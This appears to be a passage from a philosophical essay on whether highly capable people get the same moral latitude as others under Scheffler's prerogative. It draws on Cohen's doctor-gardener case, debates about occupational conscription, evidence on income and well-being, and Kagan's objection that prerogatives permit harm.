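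Olson (2010), in *The endowment tax puzzle*, describes the general difficulty. It seems plainly wrong to tax a philosophy professor so heavily on what she could earn as a corporate lawyer that she has to become one, but it is hard to explain why without condemning every other tax too. Olson argues that Rawls's explanation and Murphy and Nagel's both fail. In her view, the endowment tax is wrong because of which options it takes away, not how many, so a theory of fair taxation must first establish which options people have a moral claim to keep. Her own way of doing this also condemns income tax as governments currently run it, which will put some readers off. But the general idea can be applied to impact caps without that conclusion. Ben has no obvious claim to the option of filling other people's houses with smoke, but he has a much better claim to the option of a free afternoon.

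### The doctor who would rather garden

Cohen, the socialist who defined self-ownership, asked how much talented people may demand for using their talents. In *Rescuing Justice and Equality* (2008), he imagined a woman who could work as either a doctor or a gardener. Lang (2016), in *Rawlsian Incentives and the Freedom Objection*, calls her Sarah. Sarah would most like to be a doctor on £50,000 a year, then a gardener on £20,000, and last a doctor on £20,000, which is what everyone would earn if incomes were equal. She would do much more good as a doctor than as a gardener, and she wouldn't be miserable as a doctor. Berkey (2026), in *Productive Justice*, adds that even on £20,000 she would be better off than most people, because she would enjoy medicine more than most people enjoy their jobs.

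Cohen wanted incomes to be equal and people to be free to choose their work, and he didn't want anyone to miss out on a benefit that would leave nobody else worse off. Sarah's preferences seem to make this combination impossible. Paying her £50,000 makes incomes unequal, letting her work as a gardener leaves sick people without a doctor, and ordering her into a hospital on £20,000 takes away her choice of work. Cohen's solution is that she should choose to be a doctor on £20,000 because it is the right thing to do. He thinks she acts wrongly if she refuses, although nobody may force her.

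He reaches this verdict even though he accepts a personal prerogative, which he says entitles each person to be "something other than an engine for the welfare of other people". The prerogative doesn't excuse Sarah, partly because she would give up gardening for an extra £30,000 a year, so losing it must be a smaller loss to her than that. If a pound were worth the same to everyone, Scheffler's rule with a weight of ten would require her to practise medicine once her patients gained more than £330,000 a year, and a doctor who treats badly off people may well do that much good. Holbo (2009), in *Lewd and Prude, the Scalpel or the Hoe*, reports Cohen's related point that if Sarah would sell her gardening for £30,000, she can hardly say that her self-fulfilment depends on it.

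Cohen asks a lot of capable people, but his duty also has a limit that an impact cap lacks. As Berkey explains it, people must choose the most productive career that would leave them no worse off overall than others. If medicine made Sarah so miserable that she would be worse off than other people even with an equal salary, she could garden instead, however many patients needed her. Under an impact cap, Ben, with his fifty minutes, would probably end up worse off than others.

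Holbo thinks that the case for Sarah's duty confuses two kinds of shortage. If bombs are falling and the wounded are dying, almost everyone agrees that a doctor who is gardening should stop and treat them. In peacetime, though, there may be too few doctors simply because the government won't let anyone pay them more than £20,000. One gardener who agrees to work as a doctor can't end that shortage, and Holbo thinks that the government should raise the pay. This is a good reason to change the policy, but it doesn't excuse Sarah while the policy stays as it is, because the patients she could have treated are just as ill whatever caused the shortage.

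Mackay (2015), in *Incentive Inequalities and Freedom of Occupational Choice*, defends Sarah more directly. He argues that people have a right to choose their occupations for all sorts of reasons, including their own preferences, and that they can appeal to this right to justify the resulting inequalities to their fellow citizens.

Cohen thinks that a duty nobody enforces leaves this freedom intact. He argues that if the moral ban on murder restricts our freedom, then restricting freedom is no objection to a moral principle, and if it doesn't, then neither does a duty to accept equal pay. Lang replies that one could defend almost any principle this way, including a ban on sex before marriage. Most people reject that ban because it interferes too much with how adults live, and pointing out that the ban on murder also interferes doesn't answer their objection. How far a supposed duty intrudes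 on people's lives is part of the evidence about whether they have it. Lang is right, and his point protects the people with the most to offer from a common argument against them. A critic can't dismiss Ben's wish for a free afternoon by saying that he was never free to neglect his duties, because that assumes he has the duty in dispute.

### Otsuka, Fabre and the case for force

If Sarah ought to be a doctor, someone will ask why the state shouldn't force her to become one. Cohen called that policy Stalinist and opposed it for several reasons. People would hide their talents to avoid being assigned jobs, and planners would lack the information to place them well. People forced into jobs would find it hard to act from a sense of justice. Officials would also have to pry into what pleases and bores each person, which Cohen thought was a kind of manipulation.

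Otsuka (2008) argues in *Freedom of occupational choice* that prying doesn't explain why conscripting people into jobs is so repugnant. Suppose, for example, that Sarah had published a candid memoir about how much she liked medicine and gardening. The state could then assign her to a hospital without asking her anything, and most people would still be appalled. Otsuka thinks a right of self-ownership explains this better, and that someone who accepts the right can still support progressive taxes on talented people's incomes. But as with James Harrison's plasma, this right protects Sarah only from being forced, and doesn't affect the moral duty Cohen describes.

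Fabre (2010), in *Distributive Justice and Freedom*, agrees with Cohen about the duty but denies that he can rule out force. She argues that his objections to coerced labour fail because he supports coercive taxes. For example, officials never know people's exact circumstances when they tax them, and we accept this because the less fortunate would suffer if we insisted on better knowledge. She accuses Cohen of favouring the better off by protecting their freedom at the expense of people who need their help. She had argued elsewhere that Nozick was right about the connection between taxes and forced labour, but he inferred that the taxes were wrong, while she infers that some forced labour may be acceptable.

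Someone objected to Fabre that the two possible mistakes differ in kind. If the state wrongly conscripts Sarah, it harms her, but if it wrongly leaves her alone, it only allows harm to her would-be patients. Fabre accepts that harming is generally worse than allowing harm, but replies that it isn't always worse, and that Sarah has less to lose than the patients do. Her reply is reasonable for someone like Sarah, who would have a decent life either way. It is less convincing for Ben, who would lose nearly all his time.

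Lang reaches a similar conclusion to Fabre's by examining Cohen's reasons. Hidden talents and poor planning would be problems in the real world, but Cohen's argument is about a society of conscientious people, who wouldn't hide anything. People can also act out of a sense of justice under compulsion. Most of us refrain from murder because it is wrong, even though the law would punish us for it. Lang adds that Cohen said he would see nothing wrong with a just state assigning jobs by law, without coercion, if it had the information and respected people's prerogatives. Lang argues that once a law is justified, it is hard to explain why nobody may enforce it.

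If Lang and Fabre are right, a moral cap on good left undone is more dangerous to capable people than it first appears, because it might justify conscripting them. Berkey imagines a country that needs to train 1,000 doctors a year and makes new doctors spend two years in poor districts. Some students choose other careers to avoid the service, and the country trains only 800. To be sure of having enough doctors, it might have to force unwilling people into medical school. Berkey expects most people to find this objectionable, and he takes it as a reason to accept a duty to volunteer instead. He also finds it hard to see how the state could be allowed to conscript people into careers if they have no duty to volunteer.

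### One rule and unequal burdens

The fact that the cap binds Ben and not Ada doesn't by itself make it unfair. A weight limit on a bridge stops lorries but not cyclists, yet a lorry driver can't reasonably demand a higher limit in proportion to the size of her vehicle, because the limit depends on what the bridge can bear. Similarly, a cap on harm can be fair to Ben if it reflects what the people around him can reasonably be expected to put up with, since his talent for running factories doesn't make pollution any less harmful to them.

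Ben can still dispute how the cap measures harm. Suppose Ada's smoke reaches one neighbour, who loses 10, and Ben's reaches a hundred, who lose 10 each. If we compare people one by one, Ben has 200 at stake against each neighbour's 10, while Ada has only 2 against her neighbour's 10, so Ben seems to have the better excuse. To justify stopping only Ben, a defender of the cap must add up the neighbours' losses. This dispute about aggregation is serious, but if a single neighbour lost the whole 1,000, Ben would have no complaint of unfairness.

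A cap on harm also leaves Ben with plenty of options. He could burn half as much fuel, which would do 500 units of harm to others and still bring him 100 units, or fifty times what Ada gains. Even if the furnace has to burn the full amount or none, he loses only an option that Ada never had, because he can still heat his own house with the smoky fuel and do everything else that she may do.

A cap on good left undone takes away options from a more capable man that Ada keeps. She may spend Sunday in bed or be a gardener, a sculptor or a beachcomber, while he may do only whatever helps others most. Murphy and Nagel worried that an endowment tax might leave people with "literally one option in life", and the cap comes close to this by design. It also removes the basis of Bradford's argument about the quarterback. Bradford thought it fair to tax the quarterback more because he could live as the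 other man did and had a further opportunity. If he has to spend every day on the football field, he can no longer live as the other man does.

Rawls's views on tax include a similar contrast. Desmarais-Tremblay (2026), in *Incentives and taxation in Rawls's institutional theory of justice*, shows that Rawls consistently rejected taxing people by their ability to pay. He preferred a proportional tax on spending, so that people would pay according to what they took out of a common store of goods rather than what they put in. Although Rawls was thinking of consumption rather than smoke, someone who shares his outlook will find it much easier to accept a limit on what Ben takes from others than a limit on what he fails to contribute.

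Another common reply to Ben is that he did nothing to deserve his talent. This is a fair answer if he complains that a tax reduces his income, or that Sarah can't hold out for £50,000, because it supports a claim to share in what a talent produces. But a cap on good left undone takes his time, and he has no more hours in a day than Ada. His luck was that an hour of his work is worth 600 to others, compared with 6 for an hour of hers. Most of that difference already goes to other people whenever he works, so it is odd to treat it as a reason he must give up the rest of his life.

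Not all capability is luck. Stark notes that a trained lawyer's earning power comes partly from her own efforts, and a pure tax on native talent would arguably exempt that part. But Berkey suggests that people who have gained from injustice may be obliged to do significantly more work than they usually do. If Ben owes his skills to a school that shut Ada out, she has a claim on him that doesn't depend on how capable he is. None of this affects a cap on harm, because even someone who had earned all his power would have no right to use it to choke his neighbours.

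Under everyday morality, some people already have to do more than others. Carbonell (2015) argues in *Differential Demands* that how much a person must do depends on many things outside their control, including their circumstances, resources, relationships, psychology and knowledge, and whether other people do their part. Carbonell uses the term "sacrifice hazard" for a situation in which someone is suddenly morally required to make a huge sacrifice that they could not have foreseen. If a child is drowning, the only strong swimmer on the beach has to attempt a rescue, even though people who can't swim don't. Few people would say this is unfair to the swimmer in a way that excuses her from helping.

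So Ben can't object to a cap merely because it makes different demands on different people. This answers him completely if the cap is on harm, but only about emergencies if the cap is on good left undone. The swimmer goes home when the child is safe, and next week someone who can speak Portuguese or fix a boiler may be needed instead. But the demands on Ben are predictable and come every hour. Ordinary cases of rescue don't prepare us to accept a morality that singles out the same person every day for life.

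We can ask more of Ben without asking for everything. Berkey observes that the socialist principle "from each according to their ability" is plausible only if it requires something like a fair share of working hours or of burdens, rather than as much as each person can possibly do. People would also have to direct their efforts to where they help most. Furendal (2025), in *Reciprocity, Burden-Sharing, and the Individual Duty of Productive Justice*, proposes that everyone must make an equally good effort, relative to their ability, until society has done enough for everyone to receive what they are due. After that, people may opt out as long as they don't want a share of what others go on to produce.

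Suppose an equal effort means two hours a day. Ada's two hours give others 12 units of good, and Ben's give them 1,200. Under the cap on good left undone, Ada would owe no time and Ben would owe more than fifteen hours. Under the two-hour rule, Ben still leaves 8,400 units undone every day, and some of those units may be people's lives. If that is a reason to ask for more time, it is hard to see why a critic should ask Ben for a third hour before asking Ada for her first.

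## If capable people also gain more for themselves, does the balance stay the same?

An hour in bed is worth about as much to Ada as to Ben, so it seems fair to ask each of them for the same amount of time. But Ben gains 200 units from burning the cheap fuel, while Ada gains only 2. This suggests a reply to critics who say that prerogatives narrow as capability grows. Others can lose more when capable people put themselves first, but capable people also have more to lose by holding back, so perhaps the balance between their interests and everyone else's stays the same.

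People who argue this way may mean that capable people gain more when they favour themselves, which would increase the sacrifice in Scheffler's rule. Or they may mean that other people also benefit more, as customers do when an inventor gets rich, which would reduce the shortfall.

### When the verdict stays the same

Suppose a choice gives the agent a gain of B and costs other people C. Giving it up would be a sacrifice of B. Her own gain counts in the impartial total too, so the shortfall is C − B, and Scheffler's rule lets her go ahead when

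C − B ≤ M × B, or equivalently C ≤ (M + 1) × B.

With M at 10, an agent may impose a loss on others of up to eleven times her own gain. Ada gains 2, so her limit is 22, and her smoke harms her neighbours by 10. Ben gains 200, so his limit is 2,200, and his smoke harms the people around him by 1,000. If someone is k times more capable than Ada, and this multiplies both the gain and the loss by k, then k cancels from both sides of the condition. The verdict is therefore the same as Ada's, even if k is a million.

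Latitude narrows only if the burden on others grows faster than the agent's own gain, so a critic can't show that it narrows just by pointing out that capable people have larger effects. For example, a woman who takes up the piano may enjoy it far more after ten years of practice, while the neighbours hear the same amount of noise, so her latitude widens.

But if the owner's gain grows only with the fourth root of k, so that doubling it takes sixteen times the capability, while the harm to others still grows in proportion to k, the permission ends at a k of about 2.9. At a k of 100, the owner gains 6.3 and may cause others about 70 in harm, but the smoke causes 1,000.

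The reply also doesn't help people who want to rest. The specialist's medical skill makes her evenings more valuable to other people, but she gains no more from resting than she would without it. At best, the argument protects people who use their capability for their own benefit, as Ben does with his factory.

### What more money does for people who already have it

Wealth is a convenient capability to test because psychologists have studied how well-being changes with income. In 2010, Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that Americans' day-to-day happiness stopped rising at about $75,000 a year. The psychologist Matthew Killingsworth later found that happiness kept rising above that income. He and Kahneman then reanalysed his data, with Barbara Mellers as facilitator.

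*Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) used about 1.7 million reports from 33,391 employed American adults. Phone prompts, typically three times a day for several weeks, asked participants to mark how they felt on a scale from "very bad" to "very good". Average happiness rose in a straight line with the logarithm of household income, well beyond $200,000. Among the least happy 15 to 20 per cent, the line went nearly flat above $100,000, perhaps because money doesn't relieve bereavement or depression. Among the happiest 30 per cent, it became steeper. All these differences were small, with the median person on $250,000 only about five points happier, on a 100-point scale, than the median person on $15,000.

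Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, reanalysed the data and found no strong evidence that the line flattens for unhappy people. He also noted that there is little data above $200,000. But neither he nor the original team found that happiness rises anywhere near in proportion to income. Even the steeper line for the happiest people is steep only on a logarithmic scale, where $100,000 and $200,000 are as far apart as $1 million and $2 million.

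If well-being follows the logarithm of income, a 10 per cent rise in income brings the same gain at every level, as Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Income Inequality in America Is Hurting Collective Happiness* explains. Suppose Ben is a hundred times richer than Ada, and cheap fuel raises both their incomes by the same percentage. He saves a hundred times as much money, but he gains the same 2 units of well-being as she does. His limit is then 22, and the permission ends at a k of only 2.2, lower than under the fourth-root assumption.

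On the same curve, a dollar is worth eleven times as much to someone with an eleventh of the income. A person with a weight of ten may therefore keep a dollar rather than give it to anyone with at least an eleventh of her income. Knowledge at Wharton compares workers on $40,000 with executives on $4 million, for whom the same sum would add a hundredth as much happiness. If there were enough such workers to help, an executive with a weight of ten would have to keep giving until her income fell to about $440,000. A colleague on $400,000 with the same weight could keep everything.

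All this assumes that income causes the difference in happiness. Rohrer and Wenz (2024), in *Inappropriate causal assumptions underlie Killingsworth, Kahneman, and Mellers’ conclusions*, object that the reanalysis compared different people at one time without adjusting for any other differences between them. Healthy people, for example, may both earn more and feel better. Dwyer and Dunn (2022), in *Wealth redistribution promotes happiness*, avoided this problem with an experiment. They compared 200 people in seven countries who had each received $10,000 from anonymous donors with a control group that got nothing. The money made people substantially happier. Pinker, in *How Happy Can a Windfall Make You?*, reports that recipients who earned $10,000 a year gained twice as much happiness as those in the same country who earned $100,000.

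This result is more favourable to Ben. If we add the windfall to one year's income, a logarithmic curve predicts a sevenfold difference between those two groups, but the observed difference was twofold. The result fits better if well-being grows with roughly the two-thirds power of income. But a one-off gift isn't a permanent rise, and we shouldn't put much trust in a curve fitted to two income levels and extended to factory owners.

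The table shows what various assumptions imply for Ben, whose smoke costs others 1,000.

| How the owner's gain grows with capability | Permission ends at k = | Gain at k = 100 | Most Ben may cost others |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion | never | 200 | 2,200 |
| With the two-thirds power | 10.6 | 43 | 474 |
| With the square root | 4.8 | 20 | 220 |
| With the fourth root | 2.9 | 6.3 | 70 |
| Not at all (logarithmic well-being) | 2.2 | 2 | 22 |

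Ben would keep his permission only if his gain grew at least as fast as capability raised to the power of 0.83, which is close to proportional.

Ordinary surveys can't settle whether the very rich are an exception, because they include so few of them. Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues point out that only 0.67 per cent of people in a large German survey had household incomes above $120,000. Killingsworth later compared his American workers with two groups from earlier studies, millionaires from around the world and members of the Forbes 400 list of the richest Americans. The rich were much more satisfied with their lives than even the best-paid workers, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Money Buy Happiness for Millionaires?*. BNN Bloomberg's *You can never have too much money, happiness researcher finds* (2024) gives averages between 5.5 and 6 out of 7 for people worth millions or billions,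 and about 4.6 for people earning around $100,000.

Capable people probably do gain more for themselves, and the difference of 0.9 to 1.4 points is large by the standards of this research. But the gain is far smaller in proportion than the difference in money, since a billion dollars is ten thousand years' pay at $100,000 a year.

A defender may object that no one can report a gain of that size on a seven-point scale. *Time is Knowledge* (2024) shows that a flattening curve of reported happiness doesn't establish that happiness itself flattens, because people may become more reluctant to move up the scale as they get happier. This is a real weakness in the evidence, but the reluctance would have to be extreme to save Ben's case. Someone who remembers being poor is unlikely to agree that going from $100,000 a year to $10 million is worth more than fifty times as much as going from $15,000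 to $100,000, as the 0.83 power implies.

Other evidence is worse for Ben. In *Machine learning in the prediction of human wellbeing*, Oparina, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) analysed more than a million survey responses from Germany, Britain and the United States, using algorithms that could fit a curve of any shape. Life satisfaction followed the logarithm of income over much of the range, then stopped rising at about €50,000 in Germany and £40,000 in Britain, after adjustment for household size. They found no plateau in the American data, but the top income band there began at $100,000, so they could hardly have detected one above that level. If the plateau is real, a person above it would sacrifice nothing by giving up extra income, and multiplying that sacrifice by eleven would make no difference.

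Some of what people gain from a high income may also come at other people's expense. Quispe-Torreblanca, De Neve and Brown (2026), in *Social status and the relationship between income rank and well-being*, used data on more than 90,000 people in 109 countries. In 80 per cent of the countries, well-being was more closely associated with a person's national income rank than with the amount they earned. If Ben's gain comes from his rank, he can move up only by moving someone else down, and that person's loss should be counted against his gain, along with the smoke.

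### Do large projects escape diminishing returns?

A defender can say that all of this concerns moods and satisfaction, whereas a prerogative is meant to protect people's projects. A tenth car adds little to the first nine, but an astronomer who wants to map as much of the sky as possible can use any amount of money. With a hundred times the resources, she can map a hundred times as much.

The claim that capable people also gain more for themselves is partly right, because many projects are worth little until they are finished. Half a telescope is useless, so for someone saving up for one, the last thousand dollars may matter far more than the first. Suppose Ben wants to build an observatory that would be worth 100 units to him, but others would lose 1,000, perhaps because he would stop doing something more useful. He may build it, since the loss to others is below his limit of 1,100. People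 with less money never face this choice, so here greater capability makes a project possible and the prerogative protects it. But the next telescope needs its own justification. If others would lose 10,000, it would have to be worth more than 900 to him.

The rest of the argument is flawed because it uses the size of what a person wants to measure how much she would lose by not getting it. Someone who has spent thirty years mapping one patch of sky from a garden shed may be as devoted to it as the director of a major observatory is to the whole sky. If both had to stop, the director wouldn't obviously lose more, and it is very hard to believe that she would lose a thousand times more.

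Defenders of equal prerogatives have particular reason to accept that capable people don't necessarily lose more when they give up their projects. They argued that the surgeon's concerns deserve the same extra weight as the clerk's because she cares about her life in the same way he cares about his. The weight given to a loss is separate from its size, so someone could hold that the surgeon's loss gets equal weight but is much larger. But if the amateur cellist is as devoted as the soloist, as Williams's account of commitments allows, then giving up the cello is about as bad for one as for the other.

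A capable person whose losses did grow in step with her power would also be an uncomfortable case. Nozick objected to utilitarianism by imagining "utility monsters", creatures who get so much more out of everything than the rest of us that a utilitarian would have to sacrifice everyone to them. A defender who says that powerful people keep their latitude because they have a thousand times as much at stake is defending a milder version of the utility monster.

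The director might have a better case if her project were to help other people, for instance by eradicating a disease. Then a thousand times the capability could mean a thousand times the success at something plainly worth wanting. But she would hardly need a prerogative to pursue that project, because she would be doing little or no less good than she could.

In a Nautilus interview, *Does More Money Make Us Happier?* (2023), Killingsworth attributes about three quarters of the link between income and happiness to people's sense of control over their lives. Control over one's own life is close to what a prerogative is supposed to protect, so this evidence concerns more than spending on things like cars and restaurants. But a person can have only so much control over her own life. Once she can choose where she lives, whom she works with and when she goes home, more money mainly gives her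 control over other people's lives.

Money also seems to add less to people's happiness at work than to their happiness at leisure, and many people's projects are their work. Knowledge at Wharton's *More Money Makes People Happier, but Not at Work* describes a study of nearly 30,000 employed Americans by Killingsworth. He found that better-paid people were happier outside working hours but mostly no happier, or slightly less happy, while working. The exception was the top 3 per cent, who earned between $200,000 and $600,000 and reported the most happiness at work. He suspects this is because they have more control over their jobs. So very successful people may get something from their work that others don't, but it is small compared with the growth in their power to help or harm others.

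### Benefits to everybody else

The other version of the reply starts from the fact that most people who get rich do so by selling something. A factory owner who wants more profit and invents a cheaper way to heat houses also makes his customers warmer. Perhaps a capable person helps others so much by pursuing her own interests that this makes up for whatever else she could have done for them.

The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that businesses introducing new technology kept about 2.2 per cent of its value in the American economy outside farming between 1948 and 2001. On that estimate, other people gained about $44 for every dollar the innovators kept. Most of that went to consumers, mainly through lower prices. Nordhaus also estimated that innovators captured about 7 per cent at first, and that their extra profits then fell by about a fifth a year as others caught up.

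In *Wealth Without Limits*, Flanigan and Freiman (2022) defend billionaires against proposals to tax extreme wealth away. They argue that billionaires are typically better placed than public officials to benefit poor people and solve problems that need many people to act together. They also think corporate leaders tend to be more accountable to their fellow citizens than officials are. In an interview excerpted in Stewart-Williams's *In Praise of Billionaires*, they say that people who become billionaires in a market do it by "baking more pie". They add that much government spending goes to middle-class retirees rather than to the poor, and that a billionaire who keeps her money invested may do more good in the long run than one who gives it away.

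Their main opponent is the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns. In *What, if Anything, is Wrong with Extreme Wealth?* (2019), she proposes upper limits on each person's income and wealth, a view she calls limitarianism. She argues that very rich people can undermine political equality and that there are better uses for their surplus money, which she defines as whatever they have beyond what they need to flourish as fully as possible. Daily Maverick's *Extreme wealth corrodes democracy* (2025) lists some chapters of her later book, in which she argues that extreme wealth keeps poor people poor and that much of it is "dirty money".

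In Scheffler's terms, surplus money is money whose loss would be no sacrifice, so nobody could have a prerogative to keep it while someone else needed it. Axelsen and Nielsen similarly conclude in *What's Wrong With Extreme Wealth?* that if extra money does nothing for its holder, nothing of moral importance is lost by taking it to help people who have too little. They define extreme wealth roughly as having more than $5 million, or an income above $500,000. Killingsworth's figures suggest that people well above that line still benefit from additional money, if life satisfaction is a fair measure. Robeyns needn't accept that measure, because she uses a more objective standard of flourishing. A critic who relies on the logarithmic curve doesn't need a sharp line, because an extra dollar matters so little to a person with $50 million that almost any use for it in a poor household would outweigh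 her interest in it by more than eleven to one.

Axelsen and Nielsen also describe a feedback loop in which rich people use their money to change rules and norms to their own advantage, and so become richer still. Anyone who credits Ben with his customers' gains must also count effects like these against him. Flanigan and Freiman's point about accountability partly answers this, since customers can stop buying from a company tomorrow, while voters may wait years to remove an official. But people who never bought anything from the company can't put this pressure on it, and neither can people who can't do without what it sells.

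Nordhaus's figure is limited evidence about a particular rich person because it is an average for innovation across an economy, and some people get rich by inheriting a fortune or owning the only port. It also counts everything that innovations contributed, including what would have happened without a particular innovator. If a rival would have brought out the same heating system a year later, Ben is responsible for only one year of warmer houses.

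Above all, the figure concerns only how people make their money, not how they spend it. Once Ben has sold his heating systems, his customers have had their $44. Their gains don't help him justify spending his own dollar on a yacht, because he could have sold them the heating systems and given the dollar away. He could reply that he would never have bothered to invent anything without the prospect of a yacht. That may be a good reason for a government not to tax him too heavily, but it is a poor reason for Ben to buy the yacht, since he can decide to go on inventing without it.

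Flanigan and Freiman's argument about philanthropy is even less use to a man who wants a yacht. They defend leaving money with billionaires partly because billionaires can do so much for poor people with it. If they are right, Ben has a better answer to the tax collector. He also has more reason to think that he ought to give the money away, since it would do a great deal of good in his hands. (Their essay is about taxation, and someone could accept all of it while holding that billionaires have very demanding private duties.)

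### Counting the benefits once

Even if all the factual claims made on behalf of capable people are true, those claims can support only limited conclusions about prerogatives, because the shortfall already includes every benefit to other people.

If the gains from Ben's heating system follow Nordhaus's ratio, he will gain 100 units by developing it and his customers will gain 4,400. He could instead design cheap water filters, which would earn him nothing but would do 5,000 units of good for others. Choosing heating therefore leaves a shortfall of 600 for other people, which is within his limit of 1,100, so he may do it. If his customers had gained nothing, the shortfall would have been the full 5,000, and he would have had to make the filters. Their gains change the verdict by reducing the shortfall, while the weight on his own interests stays at ten.

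If the filters would have done only 4,000 units of good, heating would have been the best thing he could do, and even a strict act-consequentialist would have told him to do it. The more others benefit when a capable person pursues her own interests, the less she needs a prerogative to do so. Giving her a greater weight as well, or exempting her from the rule, because her work is so useful would count the same benefits twice.

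These benefits also don't keep a person's range steady as their capability grows. Suppose Ben becomes a hundred times more capable at both kinds of work, so that heating would bring others 440,000 units and filters would bring them 500,000. His heating customers would gain an enormous amount, but other people overall would get 60,000 units less than if he chose filters. He may choose heating only if it is worth about 5,450 to him, compared with the 100 it was worth before. The answer again depends on whether his own gain grows in step with his capability, and it probably doesn't. The benefits to others would hold his range steady by themselves only if the gap between them and the benefits of the best alternative never widened. That could happen to an inventor whose one great talent has no other use, but it is less likely for someone with a fortune, which can go to almost anything.

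Mill allowed all but one person in a thousand the latitude to mind their own affairs, on the ground that this is useful. Scheffler calls this kind of latitude a consequentialist dispensation, to distinguish it from a prerogative. An argument from the usefulness of business extends the dispensation to the one in a thousand as well, on the ground that she does a lot for strangers while minding her own affairs.

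A capable person may be glad to gain more for herself, but she can't count on that continuing. Suppose Ben sells his company at fifty and takes up sailing. He has stopped inventing, so he no longer benefits new customers, but he still has his skills and now has a billion dollars. Only his prerogative can justify an afternoon of sailing, and he probably enjoys the afternoon about as much as anyone else with a boat.

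## Does an undiminished prerogative let powerful people do more harm?

When Ben goes sailing, he passes up a chance to do good but doesn't hurt anyone, whereas he does hurt people when he burns smoky fuel. Scheffler's rule treats these choices alike, because the shortfall measures what other people lose, whether or not the agent caused the loss. So a defender who wants powerful people to keep the same weight as everyone else has to explain why that weight doesn't also allow them to do more damage. Scheffler had rejected a protected zone partly because it would permit torture, and his critics soon found a similar fault in his own rule.

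### The rich uncle

Kagan imagines a man who could kill his rich uncle to inherit $10,000. Most people believe that nobody has to pay $10,000 to save a stranger's life. A prerogative that respects this belief must let people give $10,000 of their own more weight than a stranger's death. But then the man may give the inheritance the same weight, and the prerogative would permit him to kill his uncle.

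No choice of M avoids the problem. Suppose $10,000 is worth 100 units to the man, and a life is worth 4,000 to the person who loses it. If M is 10, he may impose a loss of up to 1,100 on others, so he must spare his uncle, but he must also pay to save the stranger. He may keep his money only if M is at least 39, but then he may impose a loss of up to 4,000, which allows him to kill his uncle.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about lives. If a woman may save herself instead of two strangers, and killing is no worse than letting die, then she may also kill two people to save herself, which even an act-consequentialist would forbid. Giving extra weight to the gravest losses makes the problem worse, because someone who may give her own life twenty times the weight of a stranger's would be permitted to kill about twenty people to save it.

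Powerful people would have more chances to use such a permission. With M at 10, a killing must bring the killer at least 364 units, and few people would ever gain that much from somebody's death. A ruler with a popular rival might, as might an heir waiting to control a company. If the gain were 4,000, the rule would allow eleven deaths. It would also set no limit on the total number of killings, because it depends only on ratios, as in the case of the specialist's evenings. A ruler who gained 400 from each of fifty murders could commit all fifty.

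The evidence on income and happiness suggests that gains this large are rare. This is awkward for defenders who justify capable people's latitude by insisting that such people have far more at stake. Their argument also permits capable people to do far more harm.

### Scheffler's answer

In "Prerogatives Without Restrictions" (1992), Scheffler accepts that under his rule, anyone who may let another person suffer a harm to avoid a certain sacrifice may also, other things being equal, inflict a harm of the same size to avoid that sacrifice. He argues that other things are rarely equal.

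It is usually easy not to harm people. Preventing starvation in distant countries would use up much of a person's money and keep her from doing many other things, but she loses nothing by not sending poisoned food there. So a permission to let people starve seldom includes a permission to poison them.

Kagan's example looks like an exception because the sum is $10,000 either way. Scheffler replies that money is only part of what someone may lose by a choice. People mind losing money they already have more than going without money they never had. More importantly, murdering for the inheritance may also bring terror, self-loathing, the loss of people's love, prison and ruin. A man who doesn't commit the murder may therefore be better off, in which case he makes no sacrifice for M to multiply. If he keeps his savings while a stranger dies, he may feel guilty, but he is unlikely to suffer anything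 comparable. Scheffler adds that the victim is an uncle in one case and a stranger in the other, and that it is less obvious that a man may refuse to pay $10,000 to prevent his uncle's murder.

A killer without a conscience is a harder case, because the rule seems to permit murder by exactly those people who don't mind committing it. Scheffler answers that some of the penalties don't depend on conscience, and that a lack of qualms doesn't show that killing is good for the killer. A critic could also say that people feel worse about killing than about letting die only because they were taught ordinary morality, so the feeling would fade if everyone adopted Scheffler's view. He thinks it at least as plausible that the feeling comes first and helps explain why ordinary morality appeals to us.

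Scheffler then considers the harm to everyone else. If people routinely killed for profit, the world would be close to a war of all against all. People already decline to spend their savings on rescuing strangers, and the results are bad, but not that bad. No single murder has all these consequences, so he suggests applying the test to rules instead of acts. A flat ban on harming others for one's own ends might do enough good to justify the burden on the people it restrains.

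Finally, he describes a "no-harm" prerogative. His original version is "pure-cost", because it depends only on how much people gain and lose. Under the no-harm version, people may favour themselves by failing to help but not by harming anyone, and they may do harm only when that would produce the best available outcome. Scheffler had proposed this version in his doctoral dissertation but dropped it because he came to think that any reason for singling out harm would also support full constraints, which forbid harm even when it would be for the best.

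By 1992 Scheffler no longer found that objection conclusive. A ban on harming is easier to learn and obey than a duty to prevent harm, and it fits our natural ideas about what we are responsible for. These are reasons to treat harming differently when deciding which less-than-best choices to permit, but they don't imply that harming is wrong when it would do the most good. Scheffler thinks the argument has considerable force but allows that it may not persuade others, in which case why we should prefer the no-harm version remains an open question.

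### When the stakes are multiplied

Scheffler's point that murder has hidden drawbacks for the killer works well for a nephew who could kill to inherit $10,000. If those drawbacks amount to a loss of 500 units and the inheritance is worth 100, he would lose by killing. But the loss needn't rise with the prize. Someone who stood to gain 864 would still come out 364 ahead, and the rule would permit the killing. Power can also reduce the loss. If the police look the other way and it falls to 100, a gain of 464 is enough to come out 364 ahead. And powerful people can do a great deal of harm without feeling any horror. An owner who leaves out a safety valve to cut expenses, for example, may never meet the worker whose life it would have saved.

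The argument about general practice is also weaker for powerful people. If everybody may kill for gain, a war of all against all breaks out, but if only a handful of people ever stand to gain enough, everyone else lives under a few tyrants. That is bad enough to count heavily in favour of a ban. But the ban's benefits must also justify the tyrants' losses, and Scheffler grants that he hasn't fully explained how to balance the two when judging rules. If the tyrants' interests count tenfold there too, each of their killings already passes the test, so the case for a ban rests on side effects such as everyone else's fear.

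The no-harm prerogative avoids this trouble because it doesn't multiply any sum. It forbids murder for personal gain whether the prize is $10,000 or a continent. But one of Scheffler's reasons for it is least convincing when applied to powerful people. He suggested elsewhere that our natural sense of responsibility suits people with limited reach. A chairman whose decision passes through five layers of management and poisons a river may not feel that he poisoned it.

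The no-harm version forbids harming others for one's own sake, but it still lets people harm others whenever that would have the best results. Private citizens hardly ever face such a choice, but a minister might face one every month. For example, she might be able to prevent a deadly riot by jailing an innocent man.

### Adding constraints

Most people would say that a constraint forbids the minister to jail the innocent man. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a prerogative needs constraints beside it, meaning that if morality sometimes lets people do less than the best, it must also sometimes forbid them to do what is best.

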